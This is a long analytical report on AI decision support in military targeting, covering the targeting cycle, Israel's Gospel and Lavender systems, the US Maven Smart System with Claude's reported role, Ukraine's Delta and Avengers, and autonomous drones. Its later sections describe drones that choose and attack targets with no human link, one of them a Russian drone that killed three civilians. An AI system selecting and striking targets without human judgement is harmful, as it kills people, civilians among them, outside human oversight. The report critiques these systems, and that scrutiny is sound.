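# AI decision support in military targeting and the case for human judgement

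## What AI does in choosing targets, and where people decide

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it and checking the result. Software that uses artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing share of this work. Programs search drone video for vehicles, combine intercepted calls with satellite images, propose objects or people to attack, and rank the weapons that could reach them. Armed forces that discuss these programs publicly generally say that a person still approves each strike. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the war with Iran, who said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Ukraine's defence ministry and the Israeli military have given similar assurances.

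By the time a person approves a strike, software may have found the object, labelled it, put it on a map and moved it up a queue. How much the approval adds depends on what happened at those steps.

### The targeting cycle

Militaries describe an attack as a series of steps called the targeting cycle or the kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain, and how does AI help destroy enemy* lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. An invented example, a howitzer under some trees, can illustrate each step.

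To *find* the howitzer, a drone films the area, and computer vision (AI that finds and labels objects in images or video) marks shapes that resemble artillery. The ministry says AI can save analysts up to 90% of their time on this kind of search. People decide where the drones fly and what the software should look for, and an analyst can look at a marked frame and disagree with the label.

*Fixing* the howitzer means establishing its coordinates and confirming its status. Software can match the video to a map and compare the object with other evidence, such as radar or radio intercepts. Somebody then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The shape might be a decoy, a wreck or a piece of farm machinery. An error here produces a false positive, in which the attacker mistakes a civilian or a harmless object for a military target.

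*Tracking* suits software well because it mostly means following one object from frame to frame. People still decide whether to keep a scarce drone over a howitzer or send it elsewhere. If the video drops out for five minutes, they also decide whether the object that reappears is the same one.

The step that the ministry calls *target* covers only choosing a means of attack. Algorithms can rank the available guns, drones and missiles, and some programs also estimate how many civilians are nearby. In practice, people tend to make the most serious decisions at about this point. An authorised officer must conclude that the howitzer is a lawful target and that destroying it justifies the likely harm to anyone living beside those trees.

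To *engage* is to fire. Software may steer the munition, and in some drones it can do so even after the radio link to the operator has failed. A person gives the order and can call the attack off if the weapon and the link allow it. In the last step, *assess*, software can compare images from before and after the strike, and a commander decides whether to strike again. The ministry's definition of this step covers whether a second attack is necessary, but not whom the first one hit.

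Some platforms cover several steps at once, including the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and US forces use. The ministry says AI shortens all six steps but replaces none of them. Passing a target by hand from an observer to a gun crew could take 15 to 20 minutes or longer. The ministry now considers that delay unacceptable because a target with time to move or hide is more likely to survive, but the delay also gives people time in which they might notice a mistake.

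In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) use a broader cycle. It starts with the commander's goals, followed by drawing up target lists, then the mission and its assessment. The attack happens during the mission, but they point out that the decision to use force can originate in any of the phases up to that point. The person who approves a strike may therefore be approving a decision that other people, using software, largely made days earlier.

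### Planned and unplanned targeting

How far ahead staff choose targets depends on the kind of targeting. In planned targeting, they choose what to strike early enough to include it in a scheduled order. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls this deliberate targeting and puts the usual lead time at 72 to 96 hours. About five daily orders exist at any moment. One is being carried out, at least one is being assessed, and the rest are at various stages of preparation.

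Planned strikes draw on a target database, a list of possible targets with their locations and descriptions. A military may spend years of peacetime filling it. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports that this work was slow in Israel. Analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information fresh, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the database. AI can add entries far faster than analysts working by hand. It can also help recheck old ones, if someone assigns it that task. An entry can become wrong after its last check, since a building that held a headquarters when an analyst recorded it may hold something else when the aircraft arrives.

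Unplanned targeting, which the U.S. Air Force calls dynamic, deals with targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel mid-battle. The steps are essentially the same as in planned targeting, but staff may have to complete them all in minutes. The doctrine advises commanders to consider procedures that let staff carry out the steps simultaneously.

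The Air Force says it is a mistake to equate planned targets with buildings and unplanned ones with vehicles. Planners can schedule an attack on most mobile targets. They can also watch a fixed building for days and treat it as a target only once a particular person or piece of equipment arrives.

The person who approves a planned strike usually has time to check the evidence, but it may be old, and the analyst who first judged it may have moved to another post. With an unplanned strike, the evidence is fresh but there is hardly any time to check it.

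### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person accepts or rejects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses much the same definition. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), militaries and others have used such systems since the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand; newer systems learn patterns from data.

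The term covers programs that do very different things, such as flagging a vehicle in a video, forecasting where enemy troops will move, or proposing a strike. Wood and colleagues think programs that propose strikes deserve separate treatment. A program that translates and summarises intercepted calls does some of an analyst's work, but one that nominates people or buildings for attack lets its users hand over the judgement itself, including who might die.

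An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI. Some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update* describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that seeks out and destroys radar emitters, as arguably an early example. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon where there is a human decision-maker.

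Blanchard and Bruun see the practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems in what happens after an error. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it can attack the bus at once. A decision-support system that makes the same mistake gives a person a bad suggestion, which causes harm only if the person acts on it. Safety therefore depends on that person checking the suggestion.

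Suppose a program sends an officer forty building locations an hour, each with a label and a confidence score but none of the underlying evidence. The officer has ninety seconds for each, cannot check any of them, and accepts all forty. The program is nominally decision support, but in effect it selects the buildings that the air force bombs, much as an autonomous weapon would. The officer only delays the strikes briefly and gives formal approval. Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver" in this way. One cause they name is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

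With a human *in the loop*, a weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. These supervised weapons count as autonomous under the Pentagon's definition because they need no further human input once activated. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the definition.

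The same weapon can be used with a person either in the loop or on the loop. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the US company Anduril marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a potential target, the operator must make the final call, which puts the person in the loop. An army could switch between the two arrangements by changing its procedures or settings, without new aircraft. Horowitz (2025) notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US military policy does not require the stricter arrangement, with a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and others often say it does.

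Both phrases fix the person's position and leave open what the person knows. The officer with forty locations an hour is in the loop.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires attackers to do more than locate a target. *Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilian objects or civilians taking no part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. *Precautions* are the feasible steps attackers must take to verify a target and spare civilians, such as choosing another weapon or another hour. These duties fall on people. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC wrote that the humans using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. It also accepted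 that decision support may help to reduce civilian harm if militaries design and use it well.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of two such systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 drew public attention to the subject. Gospel suggests buildings, tunnels and other objects as targets. Dwoskin reports that Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new Gaza targets a year and the machine produced 100 a day. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to a militant group. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender's list had at one point held as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew the system was only 90% accurate (summarised in Meyer, 2024, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*). If that rate held across the list, about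 3,700 of the names were false positives. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human", in a Guardian article carried by Magzter as *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) reject this account, saying that both systems are aids for analysts, that neither can be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that a commander approves each strike. Dwoskin's sources said that vetting a recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, and Kahn and colleagues, citing Dwoskin's investigation, judge the account of decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". Yet sources in the same investigation also said that the army cut the human-derived intelligence it required for a Lavender name from two pieces to one, and that some soldiers attacked people with no corroboration. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use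 of AI in Gaza* acknowledges that outsiders cannot settle the matter without full access to the systems.

The two accounts could both be accurate. Much of the Israeli statement sets out what regulations require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did under pressure in the first weeks of the war.

An agreed review time would not settle whether anyone exercised judgement either. Three minutes may be plenty for a howitzer firing from an open field, but may be of little use for a name on a list if the reviewer cannot see why the name is there. Dwoskin also reports that senior Israeli commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not have adjusted their trust accordingly, however much time they had.

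A reviewer might not know how old the evidence is or how often the program is wrong about this type of object. Even a reviewer who knows both may be unable to use that knowledge, because the queue is too long or a superior expects a yes. Most of the military, legal and moral disputes over these systems concern what a person must know, and be able to do, for approval of a strike to count as judgement.

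## How the US Maven Smart System turns sensor data into targets

The software that displays a target partly determines what an officer can know about it before approving a strike. In the US armed forces, that software is now often the Maven Smart System, which shows sensor data, target lists and available weapons on one map. Officials say it has made targeting much faster.

### From drone video to a shared map

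The Pentagon founded Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed more than its analysts could watch. Bateman and Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, discuss a case in which five people stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot (*Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, 2026). Satellites posed the same problem on a larger scale. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

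Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, also wanted software that would help units attack what the algorithms found. He pictured a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, take its coordinates and strike. He hoped Google would build the map, along with algorithms to label objects in drone video. But Google employees protested against working on war, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose products he already knew. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Palantir took some persuading because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. Palantir's pilot became the Maven Smart System. People often call the platform just Maven, though Project Maven is a wider programme that also develops computer-vision models.

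Much of the development took place with the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps' first test of Maven, in August 2020, "did not go especially well". The corps kept working on it through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers and programmers rehearsed whole attacks together, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds fired at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), an earlier CSET study, describes a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. If an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, soldiers could ask the developers directly for a better one. At least 21 companies took part.

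In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later it had more than 20,000 users. A senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these users presumably never work on targeting, since the Pentagon now also uses the platform for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

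Maven's funding took longer to settle. In 2024 the system still relied mostly on temporary, experimental money, and Probasco heard of companies that worked on it at a loss. The ceiling on the Maven contract passed $1 billion in 2025. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. Harper gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year in September. For the 2027 fiscal year the Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a companion system for managing battles. CSIS gives no separate figure for Maven.

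### One detection, from sensor to strike

Suppose a US drone films the howitzer under the trees from the earlier example. Public demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed give a fairly good idea of what happens next, though a real headquarters may arrange the steps differently.

The drone's video is one of many data feeds in Maven. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to its version of Maven in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen significantly since. These sources include several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Analysts used to collect such material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Maven lets them open the drone video, a radar image of the same clearing and a nearby radio intercept from one map.

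Two people looking at that map may not have the same evidence, because Maven restricts data by role and security clearance. Probasco considers this a strength because it lets allies share a picture of the battlefield without seeing every secret. It could also leave an officer approving a strike on the howitzer without access to the intercept that identified it. Palantir's documents describe the view as live and synchronised, but CSIS does not mention whether the map shows how old each piece of evidence is.

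Computer vision then searches the video and puts a labelled yellow box around the howitzer. This capability took years to develop. The algorithm examines each frame separately, and in an early trial in Somalia it would recognise an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the marks flickered. It also marked far too much, and the analysts found it distracting and soon stopped using it. The team also had to work out the right shape for the mark, because a solid blob could cover a weapon on a person's shoulder, while a box left the person visible.

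The box draws the analyst's eye to the howitzer, but nothing on the screen marks a family beside it that the algorithm failed to detect. Users may also have trouble telling when the algorithm is performing badly. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can assign high confidence to a wrong label, and that militaries generally lack tools to alert operators when an error is likely. During the corps's exercises, operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped, but they had to notice the drop themselves.

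An analyst then checks the label. CSIS says that Maven makes this check "quick and straightforward", and for a howitzer in plain view it probably is. The label does not establish whether the gun is a lawful target. In Scarlet Dragon, staff then narrowed the objects to lawful targets and ranked them by priority, and a strike request went up the chain of command. The commander who receives the request sees a target that colleagues have already confirmed. Neither CSIS nor Probasco describes any display that would show the commander how long the analyst looked or what made the analyst sure.

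Software can also help assess the risk to civilians near a target. Palantir's Target Workbench, which the US Air Force uses, has optional AI that searches documents for signs of civilians or civilian infrastructure at risk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports that tools on Maven estimate civilian damage or help people do so. It argues that senior officers who rely on such automated estimates need to know how accurate they are.

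The user now selects the howitzer and gets a ranked list of aircraft, guns or other weapons that could strike it. Demonstrations show users comparing the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, which all concern how quickly and easily a weapon can get there. CSIS says the same interface includes information about civilian populations, but does not say whether the ranking takes it into account. The danger to people beside the trees depends heavily on the type and number of munitions, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that AI can reliably choose these. They would leave the choice to experienced planners and have the software gather the information.

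Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two other jobs for software like Maven, resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning the daily air missions. Companies such as FedEx and Amazon already run comparable scheduling software, and they found that the main obstacle to both jobs was access to data. The missing facts are mundane, such as how many shells a battery has left or which trucks have drivers. Individual units keep them in slides and spreadsheets, and are often reluctant to share them because outsiders might misread them or find mistakes. In one of the study's examples, the software finds two available pilots and two available F-35s that can carry the required missiles. Unless somebody has entered the pilots' qualifications, it cannot determine whether they may fire that missile, and a planner has to contact the squadron.

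This finding concerns the military's data about its own forces. According to the same study, the sharing of surveillance and intelligence data has improved a great deal over the past twenty years. Maven may therefore hold plenty of evidence about the howitzer but an incomplete record of what could hit it, and a ranked list would look the same whether or not that record was complete.

Poor data-sharing can also cause deaths. Air planners often work from separate copies of the target list. If new information moves a building to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that one shared, current list would prevent such mistakes. This argument is probably the best safety case for a platform like Maven.

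Once a person approves the strike, Maven automatically sends the target information and the order to an artillery unit through the system the army already uses to direct its guns. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the whole sequence used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Automating these transfers saves time and removes a source of typing errors. It also means that fewer people handle the target information before it reaches the gun crew, whose order is based on a judgement that others made on a different screen.

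After the strike, the user can watch the clearing through the same sensor feeds and store a damage assessment in Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If the first strike missed the howitzer, the howitzer can go straight back on the list. A report that records a destroyed gun but omits a damaged house next door would provide no information about the house for the next list.

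### What language models add

Large language models, which are AI systems trained on text, help users query and sort the data Maven has collected. An analyst could ask in ordinary English which guns had moved into the valley since Monday, instead of searching the map by hand. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns over time. He said they also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action.

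According to documents that CSIS reviewed, one of Palantir's tools answers questions about files that a user uploads, and another provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information. A 2023 Palantir video shows an analyst asking about battlefield conditions, receiving several proposed courses of action and starting parts of a plan from the same window. The video depicted capabilities that Palantir planned to build, so it is weak evidence of what US staff do now. In March 2026, however, the company described an assistant that took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

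An analyst can check a yellow box against the picture underneath it, but checking a written summary of several thousand detections is much harder, because the analyst would have to go back through the detections to find what the language model left out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would limit language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of documents that allies are allowed to read, partly to reduce the risk of invented content.

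The language model in Maven was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS says that, as of its writing, Anthropic's models had powered all of Maven's language functions. Reporters have linked Claude to two operations in 2026, the war with Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Details are scarce, especially for Venezuela. Lawfare's review of Manson's book mentions reports that Maven supported the capture, whereas CSIS refers only to an unspecified Palantir system.

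Accounts of Claude's work in the Iran campaign differ in emphasis. Manson says language models did not find targets through computer vision, but sped up the processes that allow a quick decision. Klare says commanders could use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. Both could be right, since a model can sort objects that other software has found. When a force cannot strike everything at once, the order of the list influences who is attacked first and which entries a tired reviewer reaches last. Neither CSIS nor Klare gives an example of a question that staff put to Claude during the campaign, and RUSI says the degree of human oversight of the AI functions remains unclear.

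In 2026, during a dispute over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon required its suppliers to stop using the model in their Pentagon work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide models on classified networks. When CSIS published its explainer, it was unclear which of these companies' models, if any, would run in Maven.

### What the speed figures measure

The most widely repeated claim about Maven is that 20 people can do the work of 2,000. It comes from a 2024 study by Probasco, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps, using about 20 people, had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell handled urgent targets, used more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

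CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* does not publish the measurements behind the comparison. Its summary page describes the comparison as one of "artillery firing efficiency", which suggests some mixture of speed, volume and staffing. The corps achieved its result in exercises, while the earlier cell worked in a war, against an enemy trying to hide. Probasco also saw engineers from the software companies working alongside the soldiers, but does not say whether the count of 20 includes them.

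The corps also took part in the study by signing a memorandum of understanding with CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, sharing data from Maven and letting the researchers attend training. Researchers often cannot study a military system without such access, and it does not make the result wrong. But outsiders cannot check the figure, and later accounts have presented it as more certain than it was. By 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco were writing that 20 people "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000", and dating this to 2022, while CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

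Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as decisions to strike. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions equally among themselves, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Probasco does not explain how the army would judge whether a decision was high quality.

The other prominent figures come from an unnamed National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency official quoted in Manson's book, who said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models added a fivefold gain. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson's findings, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, which appears to match the official's fivefold figure. US forces attacked far fewer in Iran, about 340 a day (13,000 targets in 38 days),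 so faster processing does not translate directly into more strikes.

None of these figures includes the share of targets that were correct. A cell that misidentified a tenth of the howitzers it saw could report as many targets per hour as one that identified them all correctly. Project Maven hired a company, MORSE, to continuously test and evaluate its algorithms, but Probasco does not report the results. A Royal Australian Air Force briefing on the Iran campaign cites experts who warn that the Pentagon lacks the staff, testing facilities and procedures to verify such systems independently.

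CSIS nevertheless concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this on the platform's design, in which users share a current picture and people validate AI-produced labels. These features make careful work possible, but CSIS would need error rates from before and after Maven arrived to show that the work stays careful at higher speed. Its main performance evidence is the comparison of 20 people with 2,000. By contrast, Manson finds that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it, according to GZERO Media.

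A comment Cukor made in March 2026 offers a better argument for the CSIS view. He recalled that before Maven, analysts spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cukor founded the project and was probably not quoting a time study, but if he is roughly right, an analyst who handled one target in a ten-hour shift would have had 18 minutes to think about it. If Maven cut the gathering to half the shift, five hours would be left for analysis. That would allow 30 minutes each for ten targets, which is more scrutiny than before, but only six minutes each for fifty, the number that a tenfold and then a fivefold gain would produce.

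Commanders choose how to spend the time the software saves. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco worry that leaders who have watched the system move information quickly will underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement still takes. They also expect officers to double-check less themselves because they will assume the system has already cross-checked everything.

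## AI targeting in Ukraine, Russia and other conflicts

In 2016 the volunteer group Aerorozvidka started building Delta, Ukraine's counterpart to Maven, as a digital map for soldiers fighting in the eastern Donbas region. The defence ministry took it over in 2023, and the whole defence sector adopted it in August 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* A year later Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered its use at all levels of the armed forces, as Rozouvan reported in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers’ across AFU*. The CSIS paper compares Delta with a long-delayed Pentagon plan to connect every service's sensors and weapons.

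### How Delta works

The people who use Delta also supply much of its data. Scouts, drone crews, fixed cameras and satellites feed its map, and staff at centres in eight cities along the front combine the data. Soldiers open the map on phones and tablets, and their access depends on their level of command. In 2024 they were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects a month.

Ukrainian drone crews can stream video through Vezha, a module that a territorial defence battalion built for its own use before the ministry joined it to Delta in 2024. Drone crews, gunners and headquarters can watch the same footage and discuss it as they watch. Avengers, recognition software from the ministry's innovation centre, runs on these streams and marks shapes that resemble military equipment. CSIS reports that Avengers can find camouflaged vehicles and tell decoys from real targets, but cites no test results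 for either ability.

A howitzer's entry on Delta's map includes a classification, a picture and information about the source. An officer who doubts the entry can contact the person who reported it. This may be Delta's most useful safeguard, and published accounts of Maven describe no such feature, but with 20,000 new objects added a day, officers can check few entries this way. Delta also never deletes data, so users can follow changes over time but have to judge which entries are still accurate.

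The howitzer's coordinates then have to reach a gun crew. Kropyva, a program that first became popular with artillery units, shows crews the target on a tablet and calculates how to aim. CSIS lists it among the three combat systems that Ukrainian forces use most. It shares data with Delta, but the two are not fully integrated. GIS Arta, another Ukrainian program, takes in reports from drones and observers, compares the guns within range and passes the mission to a suitable one, which is why journalists have likened it to Uber. Little of this needs AI, because rule-based software can compare the guns' positions and ranges.

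In 2022 The Times of London reported that GIS Arta had cut the time between spotting a target and firing from 20 minutes to one. The earlier time roughly matches the 15 to 20 minutes that the defence ministry gives for a fire mission coordinated by hand, but the ministry gives no comparable time for a mission with AI. Neither figure for the older process separates the time spent checking the target from the time spent reading coordinates over a bad radio.

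### What the ministry's figures leave out

The best-known figure for Avengers is that it identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time, while analysing more than 100,000 video streams a month. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine words this as a detection rate, which would mean that the software marks 70 of every 100 enemy vehicles that appear on camera and misses 30. In October 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* gave the same number as "70% accuracy for unique units", and RBC-Ukraine called it recognition accuracy, with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. Accuracy could mean that 70 of every 100 marks are correct and 30 are wrong, or that the software names the right type of vehicle 70% of the time.

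The ministry's wording is compatible with almost any number of false positives. One program might mark 70 of 100 enemy vehicles and two tractors, while another marks the same 70 vehicles and 200 tractors. Both would identify 70% of enemy equipment. The ministry doesn't publish a false-positive rate, the number an officer most needs when deciding how closely to check a mark. It also gives no breakdown by weather, tree cover or type of vehicle. Both armies in this war drive Soviet-designed tanks, so the software could also recognise a T-72 correctly without identifying which side it belongs to.

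The other totals measure volume. Avengers was finding about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week in September 2024, when the ministry said the system reduced errors due to fatigue, according to Espreso's *Ukraine's Defense Forces detect 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment weekly*. This is plausible, since software does not get tired. But a badly trained model makes mistakes that a tired analyst would not, and the ministry has not offered a comparison of the two. In June 2026 soldiers logged more than 200,000 drone hits in Delta, as Компьютерное Обозрение's *Щодня у систему DELTA додається понад 6600 уражень за допомогою дронів* (2026) reports. That total does not show how many of the hits were on targets first marked by Avengers, or how many struck the wrong thing.

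Ukrainian developers also use Delta's video to train other software. Through a platform called Avengers Labs, the ministry gives them 5 million labelled frames from real missions, showing everything from tanks to groups of infantry. Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, runs a separate data room that more than 100 companies can use, mainly to build systems that detect and intercept attack drones.

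Foreign partners want this data too. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Ukraine was already using Palantir's software to analyse intelligence and plan operations when Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said in May 2026 that partners could train models on "real data from a modern war" while Ukraine got new systems sooner. Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 that will give it access to Avengers Labs. A defence source said Britain was considering using the data for decision support and target identification, according to Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (2026).

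Five million frames of real combat are hard to get any other way, and models trained on them should perform better on footage with smoke, mud and camera shake than models trained on parade photographs. A model also needs examples of people and objects that are not targets. The ministry lists the military targets in the collection but does not say how many frames show delivery vans, farm machinery or pedestrians.

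### Drones that finish the attack alone

Radio jamming gave both armies a reason to put recognition software on drones, because a pilot who loses the link just before impact usually misses. With what soldiers call last-mile guidance, the pilot selects an object on the video, and the drone's computer tracks the object and steers the drone towards it, even if the object moves or the link fails. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia first used machine vision in the second half of 2023, on the Lancet-3 drone. In mid-2025 the institute judged that such drones still relied on people to tell one target from another.

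The pilot still chooses the target while looking at it, but cannot take that choice back once the link fails. If an army truck turns into a village street after the drone has locked on, a pilot with a working link can steer away. Without a link, the drone follows the truck. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell either, but the shell lands where they aimed it, whereas the drone follows a moving target. The drone may also switch to the wrong vehicle if two similar ones cross. These dangers are small when the drone flies alone for only the last three seconds, and they grow with the distance it covers alone.

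Some drones now also help choose targets. In March 2026 soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade described the Bumblebee, made by a company founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee's software helps pick out a target, lock on and guide the drone to it, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an October 2026 report on AI in the Ukrainian forces, quotes an admirer of the technology who says you might not even see a target that the AI detects from a kilometre away and marks with a square. A pilot who approves the square but cannot make out what is inside it is relying on the software's label.

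### Ukraine's rule and its experiments

The defence ministry says that a human makes the final decision to engage, and that developers receive Brave1 grants only if they follow its rules on ethical use. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. A drone that finishes its attack under jamming meets that requirement only if the pilot's earlier choice of target counts as verification. According to the same article, Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a firm ban.

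Two reported tests went well beyond last-mile guidance. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, told New Scientist about a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. He said ten small drones searched for targets and attacked them with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said of such a drone. Pilots then flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media notes that his statements are the only evidence. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will.

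Fedorov described the other test in an interview in July 2026, shortly after President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). He said that Ukraine had tried out a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, and that nobody was mass-producing it yet. He gave no details of what the drones hit. Fedorov had run the ministry for six months and was contradicting its public line, which makes his account more credible than Kokhanovskyy's. But he is also the country's leading advocate of robotic warfare, and he mentioned this weapon when describing the kind of company he might join.

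The ministry's rule may be less strict than it sounds, because the ministry also says that it limits a system's autonomy according to how serious an error could be. An official could read this as permission to test an autonomous drone on an isolated radar station. The same reasoning fits air defence. *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект* (Костенко, 2026) cites Ukraine's air force as saying that it uses AI in automated gun turrets. Wasting ammunition on a large bird mistaken for an attack drone is much less serious than killing a family on a road by mistake. Human approval is probably the normal practice in Ukraine for attacks on people and vehicles, but Fedorov's account makes it hard to call this a rule without exceptions.

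### What Russian wreckage can establish

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. According to Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe that Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that it then chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a building beside the station. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

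Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons for thinking that nobody was flying the Molniya drone that killed three people. It flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The data was not encrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would attack.

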